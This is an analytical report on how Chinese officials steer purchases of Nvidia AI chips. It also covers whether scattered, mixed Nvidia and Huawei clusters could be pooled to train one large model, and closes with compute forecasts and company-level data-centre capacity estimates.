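The NDRC may leave the sale of computing time to the market, but Chinese officials control much more tightly which Nvidia chips companies can buy. Since 2025, they have told companies to avoid some products, stopped shipments at customs and approved small purchases one company at a time. This practice, steered chip supply, has stronger public evidence than any other form of state-directed allocation. Most of the details come from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, the Financial Times or The Information, a technology news site. Nvidia has confirmed part of this on the record, complaining of "China's own limits on US imports" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *China signals approval for ByteDance, Alibaba to buy Nvidia chips*.

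### From discouragement to small approvals

The pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia's chips began with the weakened H20. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then urged companies not to buy it. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips.

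The H200 was harder to refuse because no Chinese chip matched it for training. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, but Chinese customs initially blocked it. According to MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026), Chinese officials had advised companies to buy advanced chips only when necessary. They had also discussed requiring each H200 buyer to purchase a set proportion of Chinese chips. In January 2026, the Chinese government was reportedly drafting rules on how many foreign AI chips companies could import.

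Beijing seemed to relent at the end of that month. The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*, which relays a Reuters report, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could import a total of more than 400,000 H200s, while other companies were still waiting. But one of Reuters' sources said that the conditions were too restrictive and that the companies were not placing orders.

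By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers held back after Chinese officials gave them guidance, apparently in response to unspecified changes on the American side.

On 8 July, The Information reported that officials had told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. The government had not settled the total, but it might be under 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts this at less than half of what the companies had requested.

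In late September, The Information reported on a different product, the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation graphics card that can also run AI models. It said that MIIT, the industry ministry, had asked companies how many they wanted and for what purpose, and had told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not verify the report, but within weeks its own sources said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders for more than 3 million cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

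### What actually arrived

Far fewer chips reached mainland China than these reports might suggest. The published H200 figures measure different things, and only two describe deliveries to the mainland.

| Reported in 2026 | Companies | H200s | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Over 400,000 in all | Chinese approval, with conditions |
| May | About ten | Up to 75,000 each | US permission |
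| July | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others | Perhaps under 200,000 in all | Planned Chinese approvals |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent | Up to 100,000 each | US permission, in a later report |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent | About 10,000 each | Deliveries to the mainland |
| November | "Several" internet companies | About 10,000 each | Deliveries to the mainland |
| November | Not public | About 600,000 | Stock waiting in Hong Kong |

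The August figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). The November figures come from Reuters, as published in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If "several" means between four and eight companies, they received 40,000 to 80,000 chips in total. Small numbers also came in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

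As a rough check, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in chip sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, equivalent to about 90,000 H200s at an assumed price of $27,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this revenue covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, so the real number of H200s could be lower. Some of the chips that Nvidia counted as sales to China may also have gone no further than Hong Kong.

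At the same price, the stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, several times the sales Nvidia reported. Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China by May, and a US official told Congress in mid-July that only a very small quantity had shipped. Chinese companies had therefore apparently not yet bought most of the stock.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong provide about as much compute as 600,000 H100s, a third of what ChinaTalk counts in mainland China. The confirmed deliveries add only a few percent, so Beijing's refusals have affected Chinese compute much more than its approvals have.

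Officials told companies to keep the rest of the H200s outside the mainland, and allowed companies to install them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Beijing may also have waited too long to let in more chips, because Nvidia has since halted shipments. A larger quota would achieve little unless Nvidia resumed sales or released the chips stocked in Hong Kong.

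No RTX Pro 5500s had reached commercial customers either. Nvidia planned to send early samples in December and start commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*.

### How a company gets permission

A company that wants H200s has to tell officials how many it needs and why. The NDRC then decides on each purchase separately, Tom's Hardware reports. MIIT collected the same information for the RTX Pro 5500, and it is unclear how the two agencies divide the work or which has the final say.

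A company's stated purpose for the chips matters because officials compare its request with what Chinese chipmakers can supply. According to The Information's July report, officials were willing to let companies use H200s for training but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference. If a company asked for 20,000 H200s to train a new model and 10,000 to run its chatbot, officials would probably tell it to request only the 20,000 and run the chatbot on Huawei's chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts saw the purchases as a temporary way to relieve the shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

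MIIT's openness to the RTX Pro 5500 does not fit this approach well, because Chinese companies want the card mainly for inference, which officials had hoped to reserve for domestic chips. Officials may have relented because the shortage had become so severe. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* describes developers struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents.

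Officials can't rely on the numbers in these applications. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Chinese customers have ordered over 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, while Nvidia has reportedly said it can make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027. A buyer's purpose is also hard to check, because the same H200 can train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. There is no public sign that officials inspect the chips after delivery.

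An import permit is nevertheless worth a lot of money. By the end of October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost at least 7.5 billion yuan, or roughly $1.1 billion. A company with a permit could buy them for much less. This price gap gives officials leverage over the companies and gives permit holders a reason to resell chips to rivals that Beijing turned down.

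### How quotas differ between companies

Beijing has not published a list of approvals, so it is hard to tell whether it favours particular companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were the first to be approved, in January, and MPost takes this as a sign that officials were prioritising the needs of the largest internet companies. The criteria for later applicants were unknown. By July the named companies included DeepSeek, a much smaller business, but no public report confirms that it received any H200s.

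The US government also influences which companies appear on these lists. The January approval averaged more than 130,000 chips for each of the three companies, which exceeds both reported US limits. Engadget names six of the roughly ten companies with US permission, and DeepSeek is not among them. It may be one of the others, or it may have hoped to use an intermediary. Zhipu is in a worse position because, as Chen notes, the US government put its affiliates on a trade blacklist in January 2025. If Zhipu gets no H200s, that would therefore be weak evidence of how Beijing regards it.

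The known deliveries were about 10,000 chips for each company, but equal deliveries can still favor one company if the companies requested different amounts. If ByteDance had asked for 100,000 chips and DeepSeek for 20,000, for example, 10,000 each would meet a tenth of ByteDance's request and half of DeepSeek's. The chips would also matter much more to DeepSeek, whose parent built its best-known cluster from about 10,000 older chips.

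Hong Kong has enough H200s for both Alibaba and DeepSeek, so turning Alibaba down would free chips for DeepSeek only if officials had set a national limit. Officials discussed such a limit in July, but it is not clear that they adopted one.

### Who gets the Chinese chips

Less is known about the distribution of domestic chips, although China has more of them. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Why the NDRC's 'Table-Slap' Demands Domestic AI Models Use Home-Made Chips*, a technology blog post, lists ByteDance, Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan as buyers of Huawei's Ascend 950PR and reports that Huawei raised its annual shipment target from 700,000 to between 1.5 and 2 million. These details need better confirmation. The post claims that the 950PR is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, yet it lists the Huawei chip's speed as one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the H100's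 rating.

If the list of buyers is right, Huawei is selling to several large companies that compete with one another and, through their cloud businesses, with Huawei. A chipmaker would do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Alibaba and Baidu also design chips, which they can keep for their own data centres, so neither needs an official to allocate it chips from Huawei.

The clearest report of government involvement concerns chip production. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the shortage had led the government to intervene in how SMIC divided its output, with Huawei getting priority. If the report is right, the state directed supply to a chipmaker, but Huawei could still sell the finished processors to any AI developer.

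Officials have also tried to get developers to use domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. DeepSeek was perhaps the country's most admired AI developer at the time, but officials still encouraged it to use domestic chips rather than whichever worked best, so its success was apparently not their only goal.

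On 22 May 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao made a broader appeal, saying the commission would "guide domestic large models to intensify adaptation to domestic compute chips", in the blog's translation. The quoted statement contains no deadline, quota or company name, and nothing about who should receive chips.

Chinese officials have stronger words than "guide" for a legal requirement, so Architects' Tech Alliance goes too far in arguing that the word makes adaptation mandatory. But the NDRC also decides on H200 purchases, and a company with an application pending would be unwise to ignore the NDRC's advice.

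Developers have since done much of this work. When SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, released a small model in November 2026, more than ten chipmakers had it running on their processors the same day, Chen reports. Both sides benefit from this even without official pressure, because the chipmakers attract customers and SenseTime's users get a wider choice of hardware. The same-day support is evidence that developers and chipmakers coordinate, but it has little bearing on whether the state decides who gets the chips.

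### Choosing winners or protecting chipmakers

Beijing's decisions have two main explanations. Officials may be choosing which AI developers should lead, or they may be protecting Huawei and other chipmakers from Nvidia while treating developers roughly alike. Both would involve state-directed allocation, since companies would have imported more H200s if officials had let them. Only the first would move China towards pooling compute for a leading lab.

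The public record fits a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers better than one of favouring a particular AI company. Protection explains why officials discussed tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips, why they wanted inference to run on domestic processors, and why so many H200s are stuck in Hong Kong. If Beijing had settled on a favourite, it could have let that company import its full American allowance of 75,000 or 100,000 chips without taking any from its rivals, but there is no sign that it did so for any company.

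The best evidence that officials were choosing winners is that DeepSeek appears in the July report beside two far larger companies. Officials may have wanted to help a lab they admired, but a neutral rule could have produced the same list, because they were approving H200s for training and DeepSeek trains some of China's best models. Even if officials did favour a handful of strong developers, that is very different from choosing a single one.

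Some facts that are not yet public would help to separate the two explanations.

| Question | If Beijing is choosing a winner | If Beijing is protecting chipmakers | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of each request do officials approve? | Far more for one lab | Similar shares for similar requests | Nothing by company |
| Who must also buy Chinese chips? | Everyone except the favourite | Everyone | Officials discussed a rule; no known exemptions |
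| Who gets Huawei's chips in a shortage? | The favourite, even if others would pay more | Whoever buys on Huawei's terms | Several large buyers, from a weak source |
| What happens when Chinese chips improve? | The favourite still gets Nvidia's best | Approvals shrink for all | Too early to tell |

Security and diplomacy could also explain some of the refusals, and neither motive requires officials to prefer one developer to another. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the H200s, because the chips pass through the United States so that Washington can collect its 25 percent. Yet they let the same companies run these chips in Hong Kong, where a hidden flaw could also expose their models. Beijing may also have held back purchases to win concessions in trade talks, which would fit the sudden changes of course in January and May.

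The RTX Pro 5500 may be a better test in 2027, because three rival companies have ordered the same card for similar work. If MIIT approved Alibaba's order and refused Tencent's, a wish to protect Huawei would not explain the difference. Unequal deliveries alone would prove little, because Nvidia has reportedly warned that buyers may get only 5 to 10 percent of their orders, and Nvidia could favour some customers for its own reasons.

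## Whether scattered and mixed chips can train one model

When officials steer new chips to a lab, the lab can install them together as one cluster. If officials gathered existing capacity from Alibaba, China Telecom and a few cities, the lab would get Nvidia and Huawei chips of several generations, in data centres hundreds of kilometres apart. A single training run could use only part of their combined H100-equivalents. Chinese researchers have trained models across separate sites with little loss of speed, though on much less hardware than a leading lab would want. Most of a lab's other work is easier to spread out.

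### What chips exchange during training

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the model's errors and calculate gradients. The gradients show how to change each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) to reduce the errors. The chips then change the parameters slightly and move on to the next batch, often repeating this hundreds of thousands of times.

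Engineers usually divide this work in three ways at once:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on different text. The groups average their gradients after every step, so all the copies stay the same.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model. They pass intermediate results forward to the chips with the next layers and error signals back the other way.
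- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within one layer. They have to combine their results many times per step, so engineers normally keep them inside one server.

The fastest links are inside a server cabinet. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 share links that carry 130 terabytes a second. That is about 14,000 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) for each chip. Chips in different cabinets often have a 400 Gbit/s connection each, but all the chips at a site share a few links to other cities. If 10,000 chips share one 400 Gbit/s link, each gets 0.04 Gbit/s, a ten-thousandth of the speed it has between cabinets.

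Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through fibre, while a message crosses a cluster in microseconds. Long-distance networks lose more data packets too, and the fast protocols that clusters use perform badly when packets are lost. Liu and colleagues describe a test over 1,000 km between Nanjing and Beijing in which special switches raised the speed of a connection from 25 to 96 Gbit/s.

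Ordinary training software depends on fast local links, identical chips and a stable set of hardware run by one operator, as *Agora* (2026) explains. Compute pooled from several Chinese companies would lack all three.

### Sending a trillion gradients

Suppose two sites each hold a full copy of a model with one trillion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the gradients at each site take up 2 TB, or 16,000 gigabits. Exchanging them over a 400 Gbit/s link takes 40 seconds if the link runs at full speed in both directions at once.

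If the chips calculate for 15 seconds and then wait for the exchange, each step takes 55 seconds, and the two sites together are slower than one site alone. The result is very different if the sites synchronise less often.

| Synchronisation | Calculating | Exchanging | Time lost | Combined speed (one site = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 15 s | 40 s | 73% | 0.55 |
| Every 10 steps | 150 s | 40 s | 21% | 1.58 |
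| Every 100 steps | 1,500 s | 40 s | 2.6% | 1.95 |

A faster link would also help. At about 1,100 Gbit/s, the exchange would take 15 seconds, and good software could do much of it while the chips were still calculating. A single pair of modern fibres can carry tens of thousands of Gbit/s, and the state telecom operators own China's main long-distance networks. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, synchronising at every step. But Google controlled the data centres and the network between them. *GeoPipe* (2025) still calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres impractical.

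### What less frequent synchronisation costs

The best-known way to synchronise less often is DiLoCo, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps. The sites then combine the changes they have made:

θ_new = θ_old − γ × average of (θ_old − θ_site)

Here θ_old stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ_site for one site's parameters at the end of it. γ sets how far the shared model moves. If γ is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. The copies drift apart between exchanges because they learn from different text. If they drift far apart, their average may work less well than a model that all the chips trained together.

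That loss can be large. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a training run on three dissimilar supercomputers that synchronised every 1,000 steps and spent only 6 percent of its time on communication. After 20,000 steps, the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The experiment covered only one small model size, so the gap may differ for a leading lab's model.

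Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report better results from a larger experiment in *Di-PS*. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 16 emulated clusters and compared three methods. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Synchronised every step | DiLoCo | Di-PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 69.4 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| DROP (reading) | 70.3 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

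DiLoCo lost between one and six points. Di-PS, the researchers' own system, lost one or two points on two tests and gained three on the third. The scores are so high that the runs probably began with an already trained model, which would be an easier test than training from scratch.

Synchronisation may also involve more data than the gradient example assumes. Li and colleagues exchange about 400 GB for a model with 100 billion parameters, or 4 bytes per parameter. At that precision, each exchange would take 80 seconds for the trillion-parameter model, and synchronising every 100 steps would take up about 5 percent of the time.

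### Nine clusters and 10,000 chips

Li and colleagues also used Di-PS for a real training run, which is the strongest evidence that scattered Chinese chips can work together. Over 33 days, they trained a model with 100 billion parameters on nine clusters, using up to 10,122 chips at once. Synchronisation added about 6 percent to the training time.

In Di-PS, each cluster trains at its own pace, so fast clusters don't have to wait for slow ones. When a cluster finishes a round, it sends its parameters to a group of ordinary servers, which merge them into the shared model and send the result back. However, a slow cluster's update may be based on an outdated version of the model. In smaller tests, a simple version of this method failed to train a usable model when the clusters had different speeds. Di-PS discards updates that look abnormal and gives more weight to clusters that have processed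 more text.

This arrangement also limits the damage from breakdowns. The nine clusters had 41 failures, 31 of them in one newly built cluster, but the others could continue while engineers repaired it. If the clusters had worked in lockstep, each failure could have stopped the whole run. Even at a single site, Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *Agora*. Four such sites in lockstep would be interrupted about every 45 minutes.

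The run was small for its number of chips. All nine clusters together were equivalent to about 3,300 H100s, based on their rated 16-bit speeds. Even if every chip had worked for the full 33 days at 40 percent of its rated speed, the run would have used only about a tenth of the computing that Meta reported for Llama 3 405B, a model from 2024. The 6 percent overhead measures only time, not any loss of quality from less frequent synchronisation.

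The researchers came mainly from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a national laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. So state institutions already have software that can combine different kinds of clusters, and people who have used it for a month at a time. The chips are harder to identify because the paper uses "NPU", a term usually associated with Huawei, for Nvidia's chips as well.

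Other Chinese tests have covered longer distances or used more tightly linked sites. China Telecom trained a model with 177 billion parameters on 1,024 chips over a 500 km fibre link, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. *GeoPipe* used 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres. Companies outside China are working on the same problem, and NVIDIA's model-building software, NeMo, now supports training across data centres.

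### Where the 98 percent figure comes from

The most optimistic Chinese claim is that computing power pooled over 2,000 km could be 98 percent as efficient as the same amount in one data centre. Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported this figure for the Future Network Test Facility but did not say how many chips the test used. The facility is a research network with more than 55,000 km of optical links across 40 cities, and it passed its national acceptance review on 3 December 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) calls it CENI and describes it as an open facility for testing new network designs.

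Gizmodo (2025) repeated the figure and wrote that the network essentially lets China's top computing centres operate as a unified system. The claim probably rests on a much more modest test that Purple Mountain Laboratories ran on 24 Nvidia H20s. The project's head, Liu Yunjie, also works at this Nanjing institute. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and reports a result of 97.95 percent over the same distance.

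The two figures are probably connected, but the step times differ. Liu told the newspaper that each training step took about 16 seconds, while the steps in the white paper took at least 54 seconds. He may have been describing a later test on more or faster chips.

In the Purple Mountain test, the researchers trained a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B enlarged to 101 billion parameters. They trained it first at one site and then across two, labelled Qingyang and Hangzhou, with more than 2,000 km of fibre between them. They used pipeline parallelism, so each site held different layers and the sites did not have to exchange all their gradients.

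| Test with 24 H20s | Time per step | Efficiency compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, small batch | 60.7 s | 100% |
| Two sites, small batch | 68.4 s | 89% |
| The same, communicating while calculating | 64.4 s | 94% |
| Two sites, with competing traffic | 171.1 s | 35% |
| The same, with reserved network capacity | 70.2 s | 86% |
| Two sites, with a 0.4 Gbit/s link | 185.3 s | 33% |
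| One site, large batch | 210.4 s | 100% |
| Two sites, large batch | 214.8 s | 98% |

The larger batch explains the rise from 89 to 98 percent. The long link added 7.7 seconds to a step of about a minute with the small batch, and 4.4 seconds to a step of three and a half minutes with the large one. Using the large batch was reasonable, because it contained about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is not unusually large for training a big model.

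The tests with competing traffic are better evidence of how the network affects training speed. Training was two and a half times slower when the network also carried other users' data, and reserving capacity removed almost all of that delay. Beijing could make the state telecom operators reserve capacity for a leading lab in the same way, without taking chips from anyone.

The test is a poor guide to training with thousands of chips. The model's dimensions imply that the 24 chips needed to send an average of only about 0.6 Gbit/s in each direction. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H20s would need about 270 Gbit/s. A good link could carry that, so bandwidth alone does not rule out a larger run. But both sites would have to work together for weeks, and a failure at one would stall the other. *CrossPipe* (2025) shows how to calculate the effect of delay and bandwidth on different training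 schedules, which would help engineers choose how to divide a larger run.

周 and colleagues designed their method for companies that want to adapt an existing model with a few dozen chips and don't care where those chips are. They do not present it as a way to train the largest models. Developers of large general models, they write, prefer a single site. If they need more, they choose two or three sites with the same chips, in the same city if possible. Other Chinese groups have announced impressive long-distance tests, including one over 1,500 km with mixed chips, but according to the white paper they have published too few details.

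### When the chips have different speeds

Even in the same building, fast and slow chips used together may deliver less than the sum of their speeds. Suppose a fast group of chips can process 1,000 examples a minute, and an equally large slow group can process 400. If a batch has 1,400 examples and each group gets 700, the slow group needs 1.75 minutes, and the fast group spends more than half of that time waiting. Together they process 800 examples a minute, which is fewer than the fast group could process alone.

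If the fast group gets 1,000 examples and the slow group 400, both finish in a minute, and together they run at 1.4 times the speed of the fast group alone. In practice they run slower than this because the groups also have to communicate. If mixing them wastes more than about 29 percent of the ideal combined speed, the lab would train faster without the slow group.

Chips also differ in memory, so a part of a model that fits on one may not fit on another. 周 and colleagues propose giving each kind of chip a number of layers that suits its speed, memory and connections. The best division depends on the exact mix of chips, so engineers would have to work it out again whenever a company added or withdrew some.

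*HetCCL* (2026) reports a small test of how much mixing chips slows training. Two of its four servers had Nvidia A800s, a chip made for the Chinese market, and the other two had another maker's chips. Together, the four servers trained a model with 8 billion parameters 56 percent faster than the two Nvidia servers alone and 64 percent faster than the other two alone. These figures imply that the mixed group reached about 80 percent of the combined speed of its two halves. Doubling the servers to eight increased the speed by at most another 51 percent, whereas perfect scaling would have doubled it.

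Zhou and colleagues report a much higher efficiency, 95 percent, for a run across two sites that added four BI150 cards from the Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX to the 24 H20s. However, their calculation counts each BI150 card as one chip, when each has two. Counting the chips separately lowers the efficiency to 84 percent. The extra cards increased the total speed by 18 percent over the comparable run without them, although part of that gain may have come from dividing the model differently.

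Mixed training is possible on a larger scale too. *H2* (2025) describes a system for training on more than 1,000 chips from different makers. That is a small fraction of what a leading lab would use, and the chips needed specialised software to work together.

### Nvidia and Huawei software

A training program relies on small routines, called kernels, that perform each type of calculation on a particular chip. Nvidia and outside developers have been writing kernels for Nvidia's CUDA software for almost two decades. To move a program to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers have to find or write equivalent kernels for Huawei's CANN software and then make them fast. A program may run correctly on Ascend within days but still waste much of the chips' computing power for months.

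Each chipmaker also has its own library for exchanging data between chips. Nvidia's works with Nvidia chips and Huawei's with Ascend chips, so a mixed cluster needs additional software to connect them. *H2* lists these separate libraries among the main obstacles to mixed training. Different chips can also round the same calculation slightly differently, so engineers have to check that a mixed run learns as well as one on a single type of chip.

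Using only Chinese chips would not remove the problem. 周 and colleagues point out that Chinese makers have taken several technical approaches and keep releasing different chip models. A program written for Huawei's chips therefore may not run on Baidu's.

DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia is the best-known sign of these difficulties. *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice*, a 2024 paper on a single-site cluster of 18,432 domestic chips, also lists low usable capacity and immature Chinese technology among the problems its designers had to solve. The designers concluded that the cluster could train models with over 100 billion parameters.

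Ascend chips alone can train a large model. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them, at 30 percent of their rated speed. Meta reached 38 to 41 percent with Nvidia chips for Llama 3, according to Li and colleagues. The two models were of different types, so the gap does not reflect hardware quality alone. Huawei's engineers also know Ascend better than any outside lab does, so another developer would probably need more time to get the same result.

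Training methods that need little communication also make it easier to mix chips. Each cluster can use its own chipmaker's software internally and send only its parameters to the others over an ordinary network, as in Di-PS. The lab would still need a good version of its training program for every kind of chip, but it would not have to make Nvidia and Huawei chips work together at every step.

### When the clusters have different owners

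*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) explains that chips belonging to different institutions usually sit behind separate firewalls and run software that no single operator controls. Two companies may also have given the same network addresses to different machines. Engineers can solve these problems if the owners cooperate, but an owner who wants the project to fail can delay each fix for weeks.

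Scheduling would raise more political questions. If one part of a tightly linked training job starts at Alibaba while another waits in a queue at China Telecom, Alibaba's chips sit idle. The Purple Mountain researchers staged a version of this problem by occupying chips in Qingyang that their training job needed. Their scheduler reported that it could take chips there from other work, and the training job started after the researchers agreed. If the jobs belonged to competing companies, someone would need the authority to decide which one to stop.

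A lab would also worry about what the chips' owners could copy. In data parallelism, and in systems such as DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model. If DeepSeek trained this way on Alibaba's cluster, Alibaba's administrators might be able to copy the model before DeepSeek released it. Pipeline parallelism gives each site only some of the layers, but it requires much closer coordination between sites. The risk matters less for developers that publish their models, though they would still not want a rival to see their training data and methods.

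### Keeping clusters whole

Beijing could avoid most of these difficulties by giving a leading lab one large cluster and moving the lab's other work elsewhere. The lab would train its biggest model on identical chips at one site, using the software it already has. Other companies' clusters would run the finished models, generate training data and carry out smaller experiments.

Inference is the easiest work to move. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter, and a 10 Gbit/s link can copy it to another city in less than 15 minutes. After that, the link carries only users' questions and the model's answers. Moving inference would also suit the officials who want companies to use Nvidia chips for training and Chinese ones for inference.

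Generating data works in a similar way. Developers often have a model generate solutions to thousands of problems, score them and use the best ones for further training. In reinforcement learning, they repeat this while the model improves, so the chips generating solutions need frequent updates of its parameters. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement with training in one data centre and solution generation in another. With a basic transfer method, each chip generating solutions waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters in a 68-second training step. With TensorHub, only the first two chips waited for data from the other site, which took 2.5 seconds. They then passed it on locally.

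This helps with pooling because reinforcement learning can take up a large share of a lab's compute. The chips that generate the solutions can be slower or come from another maker, as long as they run the model accurately. But if they calculate its outputs slightly differently from the training chips, training can become unstable.

Most experiments are small enough to move as well. Li and colleagues cite evidence that over 98 percent of jobs involving large language models need fewer than 100 chips. Those jobs include testing models, fixing errors and adjusting models after their main training. However, the remaining 2 percent of jobs may use most of the computing power. Some experiments must also run on the same hardware as the final model, because a method that works well on Huawei's chips may be slower on Nvidia's.

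Moving the training data would rarely be an obstacle. In a demonstration, CENI transferred 72 TB of telescope data in about 1.6 hours, according to Science and Technology Daily. That much plain text would be enough to train most large models. A lab could send its data to a new site once and leave it there.

Using a whole cluster would limit the lab's largest tightly linked run to the size of the best site, a limit that a pool does not have. It would also be harder politically, because it would mean taking one company's best cluster, unless the state already owned it, while a pool could take a small share from many companies. To use the 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou, the lab would have to move its training software to Chinese-made chips if the cluster uses them, as the first part of that site does. A lab that wanted to keep using Nvidia's software would probably prefer a smaller cluster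 owned by a company such as ByteDance or Alibaba.

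## What a leading lab would gain, and whether Beijing would want it

A lab's gain from pooling depends mainly on how much of the country's compute it receives, whether the chips come as one large cluster or several small ones. On current estimates, half of the AI chips in mainland China could do less than a third of the work that OpenAI's chips could do at the end of 2025. Receiving half of those chips would still be an enormous increase for a start-up such as DeepSeek. But the rest of the country would lose services, private investment and competing research teams, and Beijing's published AI policy mostly aims to get more people and businesses to use the technology.

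### The sum in AI 2027

In the compute forecast behind AI 2027, Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. He gives China 13 percent of that and assumes 90 percent of China's share goes to AGI, which comes to 11.7 million. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 million, so a united Chinese project would have roughly three-fifths to four-fifths as much compute as its strongest rival.

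How much of this comes from concentration depends on whether AGI's starting share is 20 or 40 percent, the two figures Dean gives. With 13 million H100e, those shares would be 2.6 million and 5.2 million. Raising the share to 90 percent would multiply AGI compute by 4.5 in the first case and by 2.25 in the second. A single lab could gain much more than that. If five equal labs had shared the 5.2 million, each would have had about 1 million, less than a tenth of what the united project would get.

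Dean's projection of the world total has been fairly accurate so far. He projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. His figure for China's share is also close to ChinaTalk's 14 percent, but both include capacity rented abroad, which the new American rule threatens. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. At that share, the united project would have 9 million H100e. At the 5 percent that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners, it would have 4.5 million.

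China's share may also shrink by 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It says Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

### How much each Chinese company has

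Estimates of China's computing power in H100e are rarely broken down by company. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers five American developers but no Chinese ones. The best substitute is the electrical capacity of the data centres each company uses. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities and found over 24 GW of capacity in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States.

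World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* gives SemiAnalysis's figures for the largest companies' data center capacity. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e in mainland China, and the last column of the table divides them in proportion to that capacity.

| Company | Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | Share of 24 GW | Implied compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5.3 GW | 22% | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 3.9 GW | 16% | 290,000 |
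| Tencent | 2.4 GW | 10% | 180,000 |
| Baidu | 1.1 GW | 5% | 80,000 |
| Huawei | 1.0 GW | 4% | 75,000 |
| Everyone else | 10.3 GW | 43% | 770,000 |

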